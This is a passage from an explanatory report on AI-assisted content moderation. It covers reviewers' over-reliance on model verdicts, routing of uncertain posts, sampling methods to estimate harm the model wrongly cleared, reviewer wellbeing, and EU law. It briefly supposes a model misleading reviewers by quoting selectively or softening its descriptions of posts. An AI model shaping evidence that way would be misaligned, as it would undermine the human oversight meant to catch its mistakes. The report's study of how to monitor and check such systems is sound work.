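| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | About 45% (calculated from the other two figures) | 69.8% |
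| Two opposing cases | No significant change | No significant change | 64.9% |

Verdicts with reasoning raised people's accuracy most when the model was right and lowered it most when the model was wrong. A verdict with a confidence score but no reasoning also caused significant over-reliance. A verdict alone lowered accuracy when the model was wrong too, but not significantly. These effects occurred even though the screen warned people that the output could be misleading. In a further test, offering to double the hourly pay of people who reached 80% accuracy did not reduce over-reliance either.

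Quoted evidence was the only form of help that improved accuracy when the model was right without lowering it when the model was wrong. This is probably because a model can find the right web page but misread it. Someone who sees the quotation without the model's conclusion can still read it correctly.

The result is tentative. The researchers compared nine kinds of help with no help, and the overall gain from evidence would not be statistically significant after a strict correction for that many comparisons. The model was wrong on only about 110 of the 280 sentences, so the researchers could have missed a small loss on those sentences.

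Other fact-checking research supports it, however. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), 80 crowdworkers judged claims that other people had written to be deceptive. Without help, they were right 59% of the time. ChatGPT's explanations raised this to 74%, and Wikipedia passages to 73%. On claims where ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanations were right 35% of the time, compared with 49% for people without help and 54% for those who read the passages.

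An explanation may also be safe if it stays close to the evidence. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), explanations that quoted relevant passages and described how each one supported the verdict caused no more over-reliance than no explanation. The researchers warn that a model could still mislead people by quoting selectively.

Evidence takes time to read. Si's participants needed about two and a half minutes per claim with the passages and one minute with ChatGPT's explanation. In the DeepMind experiments, every kind of help slowed people down. A moderator with 15 seconds per video could not use evidence this way unless the employer cut the quota.

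### Practice wore away the benefit

DeepMind repeated the evidence condition with more people so that several could vote on each sentence. Combined with routing, their majority verdicts brought the whole system to 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when people had no help. But this repeat was open to people who had taken part before, while the 89.3% came from the first round, so practice may account for some of the difference.

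A later wave of experiments makes this likely. By then, people working without help had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% across all 1,918 sentences. With routing, the system reached 90.3% when people worked without help and 90.5% when they saw evidence, so showing evidence no longer made a measurable difference.

On the 280 uncertain sentences, people who saw the full display, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence, were now less accurate than people without help (70.0% compared with 74.1%). Practice had made people better at the task but had not taught them when to ignore the model. A company that tests a tool on new recruits could therefore adopt one that makes its experienced reviewers less accurate.

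### When help pays on average

Suppose a model is right on a share *q* of the items. Its help raises the reviewer's accuracy by *g* percentage points on those items and lowers it by *h* points on the rest. Average accuracy goes up when

*q* × *g* > (1 − *q*) × *h*

which is the same as saying that *q* must exceed *h* / (*g* + *h*).

In the DeepMind group that saw evidence, reasoning and verdicts, the help raised accuracy by about 15 points when the model was right (*g*) and lowered it by about 16 when the model was wrong (*h*). Such help raises average accuracy once the model is right more than about 53% of the time. The model was right on 60.5% of the uncertain sentences, so the average rose slightly. If *g* and *h* had been the same across all 1,918 sentences, where the model was right 87.7% of the time, the average would have risen by about 11 points.

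Routing therefore changes which help is worth giving. It sends people the items on which the model is least reliable, so *q* is low on the items they review. In the later wave, people with help did better than people without it when both judged every sentence, but the full display made them do worse on the uncertain sentences. An employer who routes items should test the help on the routed items.

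Passing this test doesn't rule out over-reliance. Suppose a hypothetical model judges 950 of 1,000 posts correctly. A moderator working alone gets 90% of those 950 right and catches 70% of the model's 50 mistakes. When shown the model's verdicts, the moderator gets 94% of the 950 right, a gain of 38 posts, but catches only 30% of the mistakes, or 15 instead of 35. Average accuracy still rises from 89.0% to 90.8%.

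The platform gains nothing from those 38 extra correct decisions if it already has the model's verdicts, which were right on all 950 posts. A moderator can improve on the model only by correcting its 50 mistakes, and with the help the moderator corrects fewer than half as many of them as without it.

One kind of error may also be worse than the other. Multiplying the right-hand side of the condition by *w*, the number of ordinary errors that are as bad as one uncaught mistake by the model, accounts for this. In the example the two sides are 3.8 and 2.0 × *w*, so the help does more harm than good if *w* is above 1.9. It could easily be that high when the uncaught mistake is a missed threat and the ordinary error is a wrongly deleted joke.

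Average accuracy becomes more misleading as the model improves. If the model were right on 990 of the 1,000 posts and *g* and *h* stayed the same, the help would raise average accuracy by 3.6 points instead of 1.8. But with the help, the moderator would still catch only 30% of the model's mistakes, down from 70%.

### The record across many experiments

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI help did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

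The outcome depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Where people did, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations, but where the AI did, the combination fell 0.54 standard deviations short of the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. In one experiment they cite, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In a test of spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was also 73% accurate, but people alone scored 55% and the combination 69%.

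Models have since come to outperform people on many more tasks, so the unfavourable case is probably more common now. If average accuracy were the only aim, that would be a reason to give the work to the model. But the pooled results do not show how many of the AI's mistakes people caught, so we can't tell from them whether a check by a less accurate person is still worth having.

In more than 95% of these human–AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Only three experiments divided the task between people and AI in advance. Their average result was positive but far too uncertain to rely on.

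### Deciding first

A reviewer who decides before seeing the model's verdict can't be influenced by it. What happens when the verdict appears is less certain.

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked 150 people to judge the guilt of three defendants from witness statements. A supposed AI system assessed the first two correctly and the third wrongly. Half the participants saw its assessment before giving their own judgement, and the others gave theirs first. On the third case, 66.2% of those who judged first were correct, compared with 36.8% of those who saw the assessment first.

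The people who had judged first then saw the AI's wrong assessment and could confirm or change their own. Only 43.2% of these 74 people now gave the right answer. Ten adopted the AI's verdict, while 32 chose "medium" probability of guilt. Counting only how often people agreed with the AI would therefore have missed most of the damage.

When the AI was right, people who decided before seeing its assessments did worse. Of these people, 35.1% judged both of those cases correctly, compared with 63.2% of the people who had seen the assessments. An employer who uses only first answers loses the benefit of the AI's correct assessments.

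In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three ways to make people think before accepting a suggestion. Participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in pictures of meals, with help from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. Some decided first and could revise after seeing the suggestion, some waited 30 seconds for it, and some saw it only if they clicked a button. When the AI was wrong, people in these groups were right 27% of the time, compared with 8% for those who saw the suggestion and its explanation at once. But people with no AI were right 49% of the time.

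The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the study gives no particular reason to prefer deciding first. People in the study who trusted the AI more and liked using it more did worse when it was wrong. Reviewers' opinions of a tool are therefore a poor guide to whether it protects their judgement.

Experts may be harder to sway. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), 19 veterinary radiologists checked 40 X-rays for 33 possible findings each. Eight diagnosed first, then saw the AI's output and changed only 70 of their 10,560 judgements. They reported 65% of the findings the AI had flagged, compared with 71% among colleagues who saw its output from the start.

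This independence did not clearly improve accuracy. The radiologists who decided first were right 90% of the time, the others 91% and the AI 94%. Where the AI was wrong on findings with the most reliable answers, those who decided first did slightly better (66% against 62%), but with so few radiologists the difference could be due to chance.

Expertise doesn't always produce such stubbornness. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made numerical estimates, saw an AI's figure and then estimated again. On average, their second estimate was about halfway between their first and the AI's, and they moved further towards the AI's figure under time pressure. Experts may shift a number more easily than they reverse a diagnosis.

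How far people defer to an AI also depends on how confident they are. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) looked at 206 cases in which people's first answers differed from the AI's. People switched to the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when they were least confident and 35.9% when they were most confident. Deferring when unsure is often sensible, but it means reviewers would give way most readily on borderline posts.

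The way an AI presents its disagreement could undo the benefit of having reviewers decide first. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), the AI explained why its answer was better than the one the person had just given. These people over-relied on the AI about as much as those who saw an ordinary explanation.

Employers should therefore record the reviewer's first answer as the independent judgement. If it conflicts with the model's verdict, a second reviewer who has seen neither could decide. Employers could also combine the reviewer's answer and the model's verdict by a fixed rule, without ever showing the reviewer the verdict. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 2,100 medical cases in which combined human and AI diagnoses were more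 accurate than those of either alone, because the two made different kinds of error. That advantage shrinks if people have already adjusted their answers to match the AI.

Software can hide the AI's evaluation until the reviewer has finished their own, then show the two side by side, as in the document-assessment tool that Zhang, Lu and Zhu (2025) present in *DOCUEVAL*. They did not test whether this improves reviewers' judgement. A hurried reviewer might enter a careless first evaluation, knowing that the AI's would follow.

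### Opposing arguments, stated confidence and feedback

Seeing the case for both answers can make people less likely to accept a wrong one, as Recchia and colleagues found when people read the arguments before a conversation. It is less clear whether it makes them more accurate. In Rahman and colleagues' study of Covid-19 claims, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after people followed a debate between two AI advisers, while people who spoke to a single adviser ended at 60.0%. Carro and colleagues also found that people improved after reading a debate. When they combined several people's verdicts by a weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

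The fact-checking experiments were less favourable to two-sided help. In the study by Si and colleagues, two-sided explanations reduced over-reliance, but people did no better with them than with the Wikipedia passages. In the DeepMind experiment, the group that saw two opposing cases had the lowest average of the ten groups, though it was not significantly below the group without help.

The choice of comparison explains much of this difference. It is easy to improve on a single adviser who defends the wrong answer half the time. If a model is usually right, presenting both sides equally hides which answer it favours, so the reviewer loses useful information as well as misleading information. DeepMind's participants also had to read twice as much text as with any other kind of help, and Jain and colleagues suspect that some ignored it.

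Telling reviewers how confident the model is has not worked well as a way to help them decide when to trust it. Across the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, neither stated confidence nor explanations made a significant difference to how well people and AI did together. At DeepMind, people over-relied on verdicts shown with confidence scores, even though the scores matched the model's accuracy fairly well. The same scores were useful for deciding which sentences to send to people. Using scores this way depends on the model being less confident when it is wrong, which was not the case in the routing test by Xu and colleagues.

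Training reviewers on the model's typical mistakes is promising but almost untested. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind Vaccaro's analysis. Only ten included conditions that told participants the right answer after each case. People who got explanations without this feedback did 0.31 standard deviations worse with the AI than the better of the human or the AI alone. People who got both did an estimated 0.30 standard deviations better, though the plausible range included zero.

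None of those studies varied the feedback experimentally, so other differences between them could explain the pattern. The idea is also harder to apply to moderation, where moderators may learn the right answer only weeks later, after an appeal, or never. They could practise on old posts that the model got wrong, but that would expose them to harmful material, and a new version of the model might make different mistakes.

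Organisations could also choose reviewers who already doubt AI. Among the 2,784 participants in *Bias in the Loop*, those who were sceptical of AI found more of its errors and were more accurate overall. The study measured participants' attitudes without changing them, so it doesn't show that teaching people to be sceptical would have the same effect.

### Why independence and protection conflict

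Fact-checkers who judge a claim independently spend more time but are rarely distressed by it, because the claim is usually harmless and the evidence about it is found elsewhere. In moderation, the evidence is usually the post itself, so when a model quotes it, the moderator sees the abuse.

A model could still supply evidence from outside the post without proposing a verdict. For example, it could look up a slang word, retrieve earlier messages in a thread, or note that a photograph comes from a news report. This might improve moderators' judgement, but it would not spare them from seeing the post. Nobody appears to have tested this kind of help on violent or hateful material.

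Moderators get the least protection from harmful material when they decide before seeing the model's verdict. They have to examine every post closely enough to judge it without help, and may look again if the model's verdict differs from theirs. If the verdicts differ on 10% of 140 harmful posts and the moderator rechecks each of these, the total could reach 154 viewings.

Routing followed by unaided review comes closest to sparing reviewers material while leaving their judgement independent. In the DeepMind experiments, it cut the number of sentences people had to judge by 85%, from 1,918 to 280. People judged those 280 without seeing any of the model's output, and the combined system was still more accurate than either people or the model alone.

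But the model made about 236 mistakes in all, and only about 111 were among the 280 sentences where its confidence was low. Reviewers never saw the other 125 or so, so even perfect reviewers could not have raised the system's accuracy above roughly 93.5%.

### Mixed schemes

A platform could have reviewers judge the original independently only for posts where a mistake would be serious or where people are known to do better than the model, and use methods that protect reviewers more for the rest. The table lists some ways to combine protection with independent judgement.

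| Scheme | Closest evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The model describes the post without a verdict, and the reviewer opens the original on request | HateBuffer's button for revealing original comments, which some people rarely used | The description may leave out what matters |
| The reviewer lifts blur as needed, decides, and only then sees the model's verdict | Separate experiments on adjustable blur and on deciding first | The blur may not reduce distress |
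| One reviewer sees the original without help, and another sees only a description | None directly | One person still gets the full exposure |
| The model routes uncertain posts to unaided reviewers | DeepMind's fact-checking experiments | Nobody sees the model's confident mistakes |

Nobody seems to have tested any of these with harmful material while measuring both reviewers' distress and their accuracy on cases the model gets wrong. Some evidence supports the separate parts, but it doesn't show how they would work together.

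The description without a verdict is the most appealing, because it could remove most of the vivid detail. For a video, the model might generate the description "One person beats another, the victim appears to be a child, and the caption praises the attacker." The reviewer could answer "remove", "keep" or "can't tell", and open the video only if they can't tell or if the punishment depends on how severe the violence is.

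Even without a verdict, the model would still influence the reviewer, because its description can omit or soften things just as a summary can. The evidence that worked at DeepMind consisted of exact quotations from other sources, which a model can select badly but can't soften. A description in the model's own words is closer to the reasoning that misled people.

Suppose a moderator gets descriptions of 140 harmful posts a day and opens 56 of the posts, or 40%, which cuts exposure to the originals by 60%. If seven of the descriptions are misleading and look no different from the others, the moderator will open about three of those seven posts and judge the other four on false information. If the misleading descriptions sound more innocent than the rest, the moderator will open even fewer of the seven.

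Using two reviewers would catch some of these cases. If a platform now has two people view each of the 140 posts, that makes 280 viewings. If one of them reads a description first and again opens 40% of the originals, the total falls by 30%, to 196. When the two disagree, a third person can look at the original, which adds viewings only for disputed posts. The reviewers could swap roles each day so that neither always gets the worse job.

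## How can one measure what the screening hid and what the help changed?

An employer can measure these effects by rechecking random samples of what the model decided alone, having some reviewers work without AI help, slipping in posts it knows the model misjudges, and tracking reviewers' health for months. Each method can mislead, and no major platform appears to publish the results of all four.

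### Rechecking what the model decided alone

To estimate how much harm a model has wrongly cleared, an employer can take these steps:

1. Draw posts at random from the cleared pile, whatever score the model gave them.
2. Mix them into the ordinary queue without the model's verdicts.
3. Have reviewers judge them as usual, with a second reviewer checking every post they call harmful and some that they don't.
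4. Multiply the share of harmful posts in the sample by the size of the pile.

In the earlier routing example, the model cleared 83,000 of 100,000 reported posts. If reviewers find 10 harmful posts in a random sample of 2,000 cleared posts, the rate is 0.5%, which implies about 415 harmful posts among the 83,000, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 200 to 760. At 500 posts a day, the check takes four working days and exposes reviewers to only ten harmful posts.

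Checking the 7,000 posts that the model removed is much harder on people, because nearly all of them are harmful. The table also includes the posts that reviewers saw and kept. It assumes, as before, that reviewers catch 85% of the harmful posts in their queue and remove no harmless ones.

| Pile | Posts rechecked | Harmful posts people see | Mistakes found | Estimated mistakes in the pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
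| Cleared by the model (83,000) | 2,000 | 10 | 10 | 415 (200 to 760) |
| Removed by the model (7,000) | 500 | 486 | 14 | 196 (110 to 325) |
| Kept by reviewers (7,620) | 500 | 28 | 28 | 427 (290 to 610) |

One person who rechecked all 500 sampled removals in a day would see 486 harmful posts, almost ten times as many as a reviewer saw in a day before the platform used a model. If 50 reviewers split the sample, each would see about ten. The platform could also show reviewers only one copy of a picture that users have posted many times. If it relied on appeals instead, reviewers wouldn't have to recheck the sample, but the platform would miss every wrongful removal that the user didn't contest.

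Reviewers should not know which posts come from the cleared pile, because people who expect to find nothing tend to miss things. Mixing the 2,000 cleared posts into the queue of 10,000 hides their origin and also lowers the share of harmful posts in the queue from 28% to 23%.

Small errors by the people doing the check can badly distort the result. If they wrongly call 0.5% of the harmless posts harmful, they will report about 20 harmful posts instead of 10, and the estimate for the pile will double. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* gives the same warning about its estimates of how many users show signs of psychosis or suicidal thinking. Such conversations are so rare that a slight change in how the company measures them can greatly change the rate it reports. Having a second reviewer check each post marked harmful removes most of the false alarms, but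 it doesn't catch harmful posts that the first reviewer missed.

The sample also covers only posts that somebody reported. Measuring harm that nobody reports requires a random sample of everything on the platform.

### When the sample contains nothing harmful

Finding nothing harmful in a sample doesn't prove that the pile is clean. If a share *p* of the pile is harmful, the chance that *n* random posts include no harmful ones is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So if a random sample of *n* posts includes no harmful ones, one can be 95% confident that the harmful share is below 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three.

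For a clean sample of 2,000 the limit is 0.15%, so the cleared pile of 83,000 could still contain about 125 harmful posts. That may be acceptable for crude insults but not for credible death threats. To be confident that the pile contained fewer than ten threats, the platform would need a clean sample of almost 25,000 posts, or slightly fewer because the sample would be a large part of the pile. Reviewing that sample would take about 50 working days, more than twice as long as reviewing the whole queue.

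The same problem affects languages with few posts. If 3% of the sampled posts are in Swahili, the sample has only 60 of them. Even if all 60 are harmless, as many as 5% of the cleared Swahili posts could be harmful. A platform that wants to know how its model performs in Swahili has to draw a separate sample of Swahili posts.

### What lawyers learned from discarded documents

Lawyers have argued about this kind of sampling for years. In American lawsuits, each side must hand over relevant documents, and software or search terms often discard most of a large collection before anyone reads it. In an elusion test, lawyers read a random sample of the discards to see which relevant documents the search missed.

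When there are many discards, even a low rate of relevant documents among them can mean that many were missed. Favro, in *Order Addressing the Parties' Dispute re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms*, ruled on a patent case in which a company had found two relevant documents in a sample of 2,397 discards. That is only 0.08%, but there were 590,706 discards, so the sample implies about 490 missed documents, with a 95% interval from about 60 to almost 1,800. The company had handed over 54. One further search of the discards found 28 more, all relevant, and Favro ordered the company to review the results of another search.

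Testing only the discards also overlooks mistakes by the people who read the rest. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, by the discovery specialist Douglas Forrest, illustrates this with an invented collection of five million documents. Testing the discards alone put recall, the share of relevant documents that the review found, at 76%. But reviewers had also wrongly rejected many relevant documents and accepted some irrelevant ones. Sampling the rejected and accepted documents as well as the discards lowered the estimate to 37%.

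Real cases show similar gaps. Forrest cites a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave in which recall appeared to be 100% based on the discards. An expert who read a random sample of the whole collection, without knowing how the software or the reviewers had classified each document, estimated it at 64%. Forrest also cites a 2024 study by Maura Grossman and colleagues, in which estimates from the discards alone overstated recall by 16 to 36 percentage points in several tests. Forrest's firm advises plaintiffs, who benefit from stricter checks, but courts in two large cases, one against Uber and one over insulin prices, have also insisted on samples from all three piles.

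The routing example has a smaller version of the same flaw. The model and the reviewers removed 9,380 posts in total. If the platform assumed that all of these were harmful and that the only misses were in the cleared pile, it would estimate its recall at 96%. Using estimates from all three piles lowers this to just under 92%, which is close to the true figure. Reviewers saw and kept more than half of the missed posts.

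### Searching for rare harms

Random sampling is very inefficient when the harm is rare, as ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size* points out about legal documents. If one cleared post in 10,000 is a credible threat, reviewers will read about 10,000 posts for each threat they find. In a targeted search, they start with the posts most likely to be harmful.

OpenAI uses a method of this kind to evaluate the safety of its models, and describes it on its *Alignment Research Blog* as LASER (2026), short for "Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively". An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. A logistic classifier is a simple model that needs little compute and estimates the probability that an item belongs to a category. LASER combines such classifiers with slower, more capable reasoning models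 to pick out the data most worth evaluating.

The name suggests a loop in which a reasoning model judges a small batch of conversations and the classifier learns which embeddings go with a problem. The classifier then scores a much larger collection, the reasoning model judges the highest-scoring conversations, and the classifier learns from those judgements too. A platform could use this kind of loop to search millions of cleared posts and show people only the ones most likely to have been cleared by mistake.

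OpenAI has also searched for conversations in which the user's mood got worse. These were about twice as likely as others to contain behaviour that broke its rules for the model.

The cases such a search finds can't by themselves show how common the problem is. If 2% of the conversations with worsening mood contain a problem, the rate across all conversations will be lower, but nobody can say how much lower without checking some of the other conversations. A rise in cases from one month to the next may only mean that the search has improved. The search also misses problems its models don't recognise. If the reasoning model labels a coded threat as a joke, the classifier learns to rank similar threats as harmless.

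An employer can still get a rate by combining the search with random sampling. Suppose the classifier marks 3,000 of the 83,000 cleared posts as suspicious. Reviewers check a random 160 of these and find 16 harmful, which implies 300 in that group. They also check a random 1,600 of the other 80,000 and find two, which implies another 100. The total estimate is 400 harmful posts, which is somewhat more precise than an estimate from 2,000 posts drawn at random from the whole pile. But reviewers see 18 harmful posts instead of ten, because the method works by finding more of them.

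This simple method is related to importance sampling, which the Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* uses to estimate how often a model produces a very rare output. The researchers sample from inputs that make the rare output much more likely, then give each result less weight to compensate. The correction works only if they know how much more likely each input was to enter the sample. The sampling therefore can't exclude the 80,000 posts that looked innocent. If reviewers had skipped them, the platform would have missed a quarter of the problem.

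### A group that works without help

To measure how the model's help changes the judgement of the people who still review posts, the employer has to send a random share of the queue to an unassisted group, because rechecking the model's decisions doesn't show that effect.

This group would judge 500 posts if it received 5% of the example's queue. If it calls 28% of them harmful, and reviewers with suggested labels call only 20% of theirs harmful, the difference is unlikely to be chance, because the margin of error on 500 posts is about four percentage points. The employer should compare severity ratings and types of violation in the same way, since help can change these without changing how many posts are removed.

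Suggested labels can change reviewers' decisions without changing the share of posts they delete. For example, the share stays the same if the labels lead reviewers to keep 40 threats and delete 40 harmless jokes that they would otherwise have judged correctly. To detect this, the employer needs reviewers with and without the labels to judge the same posts.

Some of those judgements will differ regardless of the tool, because people often disagree about borderline posts. So the employer also needs two unassisted reviewers to judge some of the same posts. If they disagree on 12% of posts, while assisted and unassisted reviewers disagree on 20%, the help probably accounts for the extra eight percentage points. A panel would have to look at the original versions of the disputed posts to decide whether those changes are improvements.

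Evaluators can also use the unassisted labels to correct the model's test scores. If the model agrees with 88% of unassisted judgements and 94% of assisted ones, the inflation formula given earlier implies that assisted reviewers adopt half of the model's verdicts that they would otherwise have rejected.

Reviewers who have worked with the suggestions for a year are a poor baseline even if they turn them off for a day, because they may have absorbed the model's standards. New recruits haven't, but they are less skilled. The best baseline may be a small, experienced group that never uses the tool, although its members would get none of the protection. If the tool blurs images or softens text for other reviewers, this group would still see the 140 harmful posts among their 500 in full. The employer should ask for volunteers and give them a lower quota.

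### Posts that the model gets wrong

An unassisted group may take months to find enough of the model's mistakes to study, especially if the model is good. The employer can speed this up by inserting posts it knows the model misjudges, showing the model's wrong suggestions alongside them, and counting how often reviewers overrule those suggestions.

Suppose reviewers see 200 such posts in a month and overrule the model on 60, or 30%. This rate means little alone, because the posts may be hard for anyone. If unassisted reviewers judge 70% of the same posts correctly, the suggestions have lowered accuracy by 40 percentage points. The employer should also count how often reviewers overrule correct suggestions, since a reviewer who rejected every suggestion would catch all 200 mistakes.

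Collecting the posts is difficult. Successful appeals mostly turn up posts that were wrongly removed. A random sample of the cleared posts turns up the more dangerous mistakes, but only about ten per sample, so finding 200 would take 20 samples. A targeted search is much more useful here because the employer needs examples of mistakes rather than their rate.

Outside groups can also suggest test material. In a comment to the Oversight Board, CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns against online antisemitism, describes an AI-generated video of Hitler dancing in front of Auschwitz. The caption reads "6 million" followed by a juice-box emoji, a play on "juice" and "Jews". Each part of the caption looks harmless alone, which makes the post a good test of whether a reviewer looks beyond a label saying "no violation". CyberWell also warns about abuse in usernames and audio, which a test made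 up of ordinary posts would leave out.

The biggest threat to this method is that reviewers may recognise test posts because the posts are old, they have seen them before, or the model's suggestion is absurd. If they recognise half of the test posts and get all of those right, but overrule the model on only 30% of the rest, the measured overrule rate will be 65%. The employer can make recognition less likely by using recent posts, retiring each one after a few uses and keeping them rare. If test posts are too common, reviewers will trust the model less than they normally do, and the test will overstate how often they normally overrule its mistakes.

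Even if nobody recognises the test posts as tests, they cover only mistakes that somebody has already noticed. If the model and the staff both mistake a new slur for an ordinary word, the test posts won't include it.

The results are also a poor basis for judging individuals. A reviewer who overrules the model on three of ten test posts could have a true overrule rate anywhere from 7% to 65%. Punishing low scores would give reviewers a reason to look for test posts instead of violations. A harmful test post upsets reviewers as much as any other harmful post, so the employer should count it towards their exposure and quota.

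### Following reviewers' health for months

Mood after a single session reveals little about lasting harm, so an employer, or preferably independent researchers, could combine several measures over months:

| Measure | When | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Mood questionnaire | Before and after some shifts | A boring or irritating shift can look harmful, and lasting symptoms don't appear |
| Diary of unwanted memories | Daily, for one week a month | Keeping the diary may bring the memories back |
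| Distress and PTSD questionnaires | At hiring, then every three months | Reviewers may hide symptoms from their employer |
| Clinical interview | At hiring and after a year | Interviews are expensive, so the group may be too small to show a difference |

People who leave are a serious problem for any study that lasts months, including the one at TaskUs. If 200 moderators have an average distress score of 12, and 40 of them with an average of 22 quit during the year, the average among the other 160 is 9.5. The team's average has dropped by 2.5 points, although nobody has recovered. Researchers should therefore keep in touch with people who leave and report how many left each group.

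Confidentiality matters just as much. Moderators who avoid counselling because their managers might hear about it are unlikely to be more open on a company questionnaire, so the employer should see only average answers for large groups.

The software should also log how many harmful posts each person opened, for how long, and whether they lifted the blur. Both the total number of posts opened and each person's daily count are needed, because routing can reduce the total while increasing how many a person opens in a day.

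### What the law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to requiring some of these figures. Under Article 15, online platforms above a certain size must report at least once a year on their automated moderation, including indicators of its accuracy and possible error rate. Under Article 42, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must report twice a year and break down the accuracy figures by official EU language.

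This is useful, but Article 15 doesn't define the error rate. A platform could count only removals it later reversed, which would leave out everything the model wrongly cleared. The breakdown also omits Swahili and other languages from outside the EU.

Article 20 requires a platform to let people challenge its decisions, including people who reported a post that it left up. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions on these complaints, and the platform may not decide them by automated means alone. But a platform might satisfy this wording even if its staff approve whatever the model recommends. The Act doesn't require platforms to measure how often staff overrule the model, or how often they should have.

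Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output. This doesn't extend to most moderation tools, because the Act's list of high-risk uses covers areas such as policing, education and employment, and not ordinary content moderation. The employment category does include AI that monitors and evaluates workers, so a platform that used an AI system to score its moderators on test posts might come under the Act. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses. Even then, making people aware of automation bias is a weak remedy, since warnings about it did little in the experiments with education analysts and fact-checkers.

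### What overseers ask for and platforms publish

The Oversight Board is preparing guidance that could fill some of these gaps. Its *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (October 2026) announces a study based partly on early, confidential access to Meta's new system. The Board asked the public how AI moderation compares with older software and human review, which cases companies should send to people, and how to test and audit the models. It also asked about appeals and about languages with little training data.

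None of the Board's six requests for comment concerns reviewers' wellbeing. The Board's access to the system is valuable because outsiders can't otherwise check Meta's claims, though confidentiality may limit what it can publish. Its recommendations to Meta on policy and enforcement aren't binding. In March, Aswad and colleagues had said that oversight should be independent whether people or AI moderate, and that companies should use audit results to retrain their models.

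Meta publishes more than most companies, but not the figures that these methods would produce. Its prevalence estimates combine harmful posts that the model cleared with posts that nobody reported and posts that a reviewer wrongly kept. In an update on the Board's recommendations for the second half of 2025, Meta points to its EU reports for details such as account restrictions by reason and country. Those figures don't show how often its reviewers would have decided differently without the model.

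No major platform appears to publish how often its reviewers overrule wrong suggestions, how their labels compare with those of an unassisted group, or how their symptoms change after the platform introduces a tool. Some of this would be sensitive, since a published set of test posts would soon be useless and could help people evade the filter. The simplest figures, how many cleared posts a platform rechecked at random and how many of those were harmful, aren't sensitive in this way.
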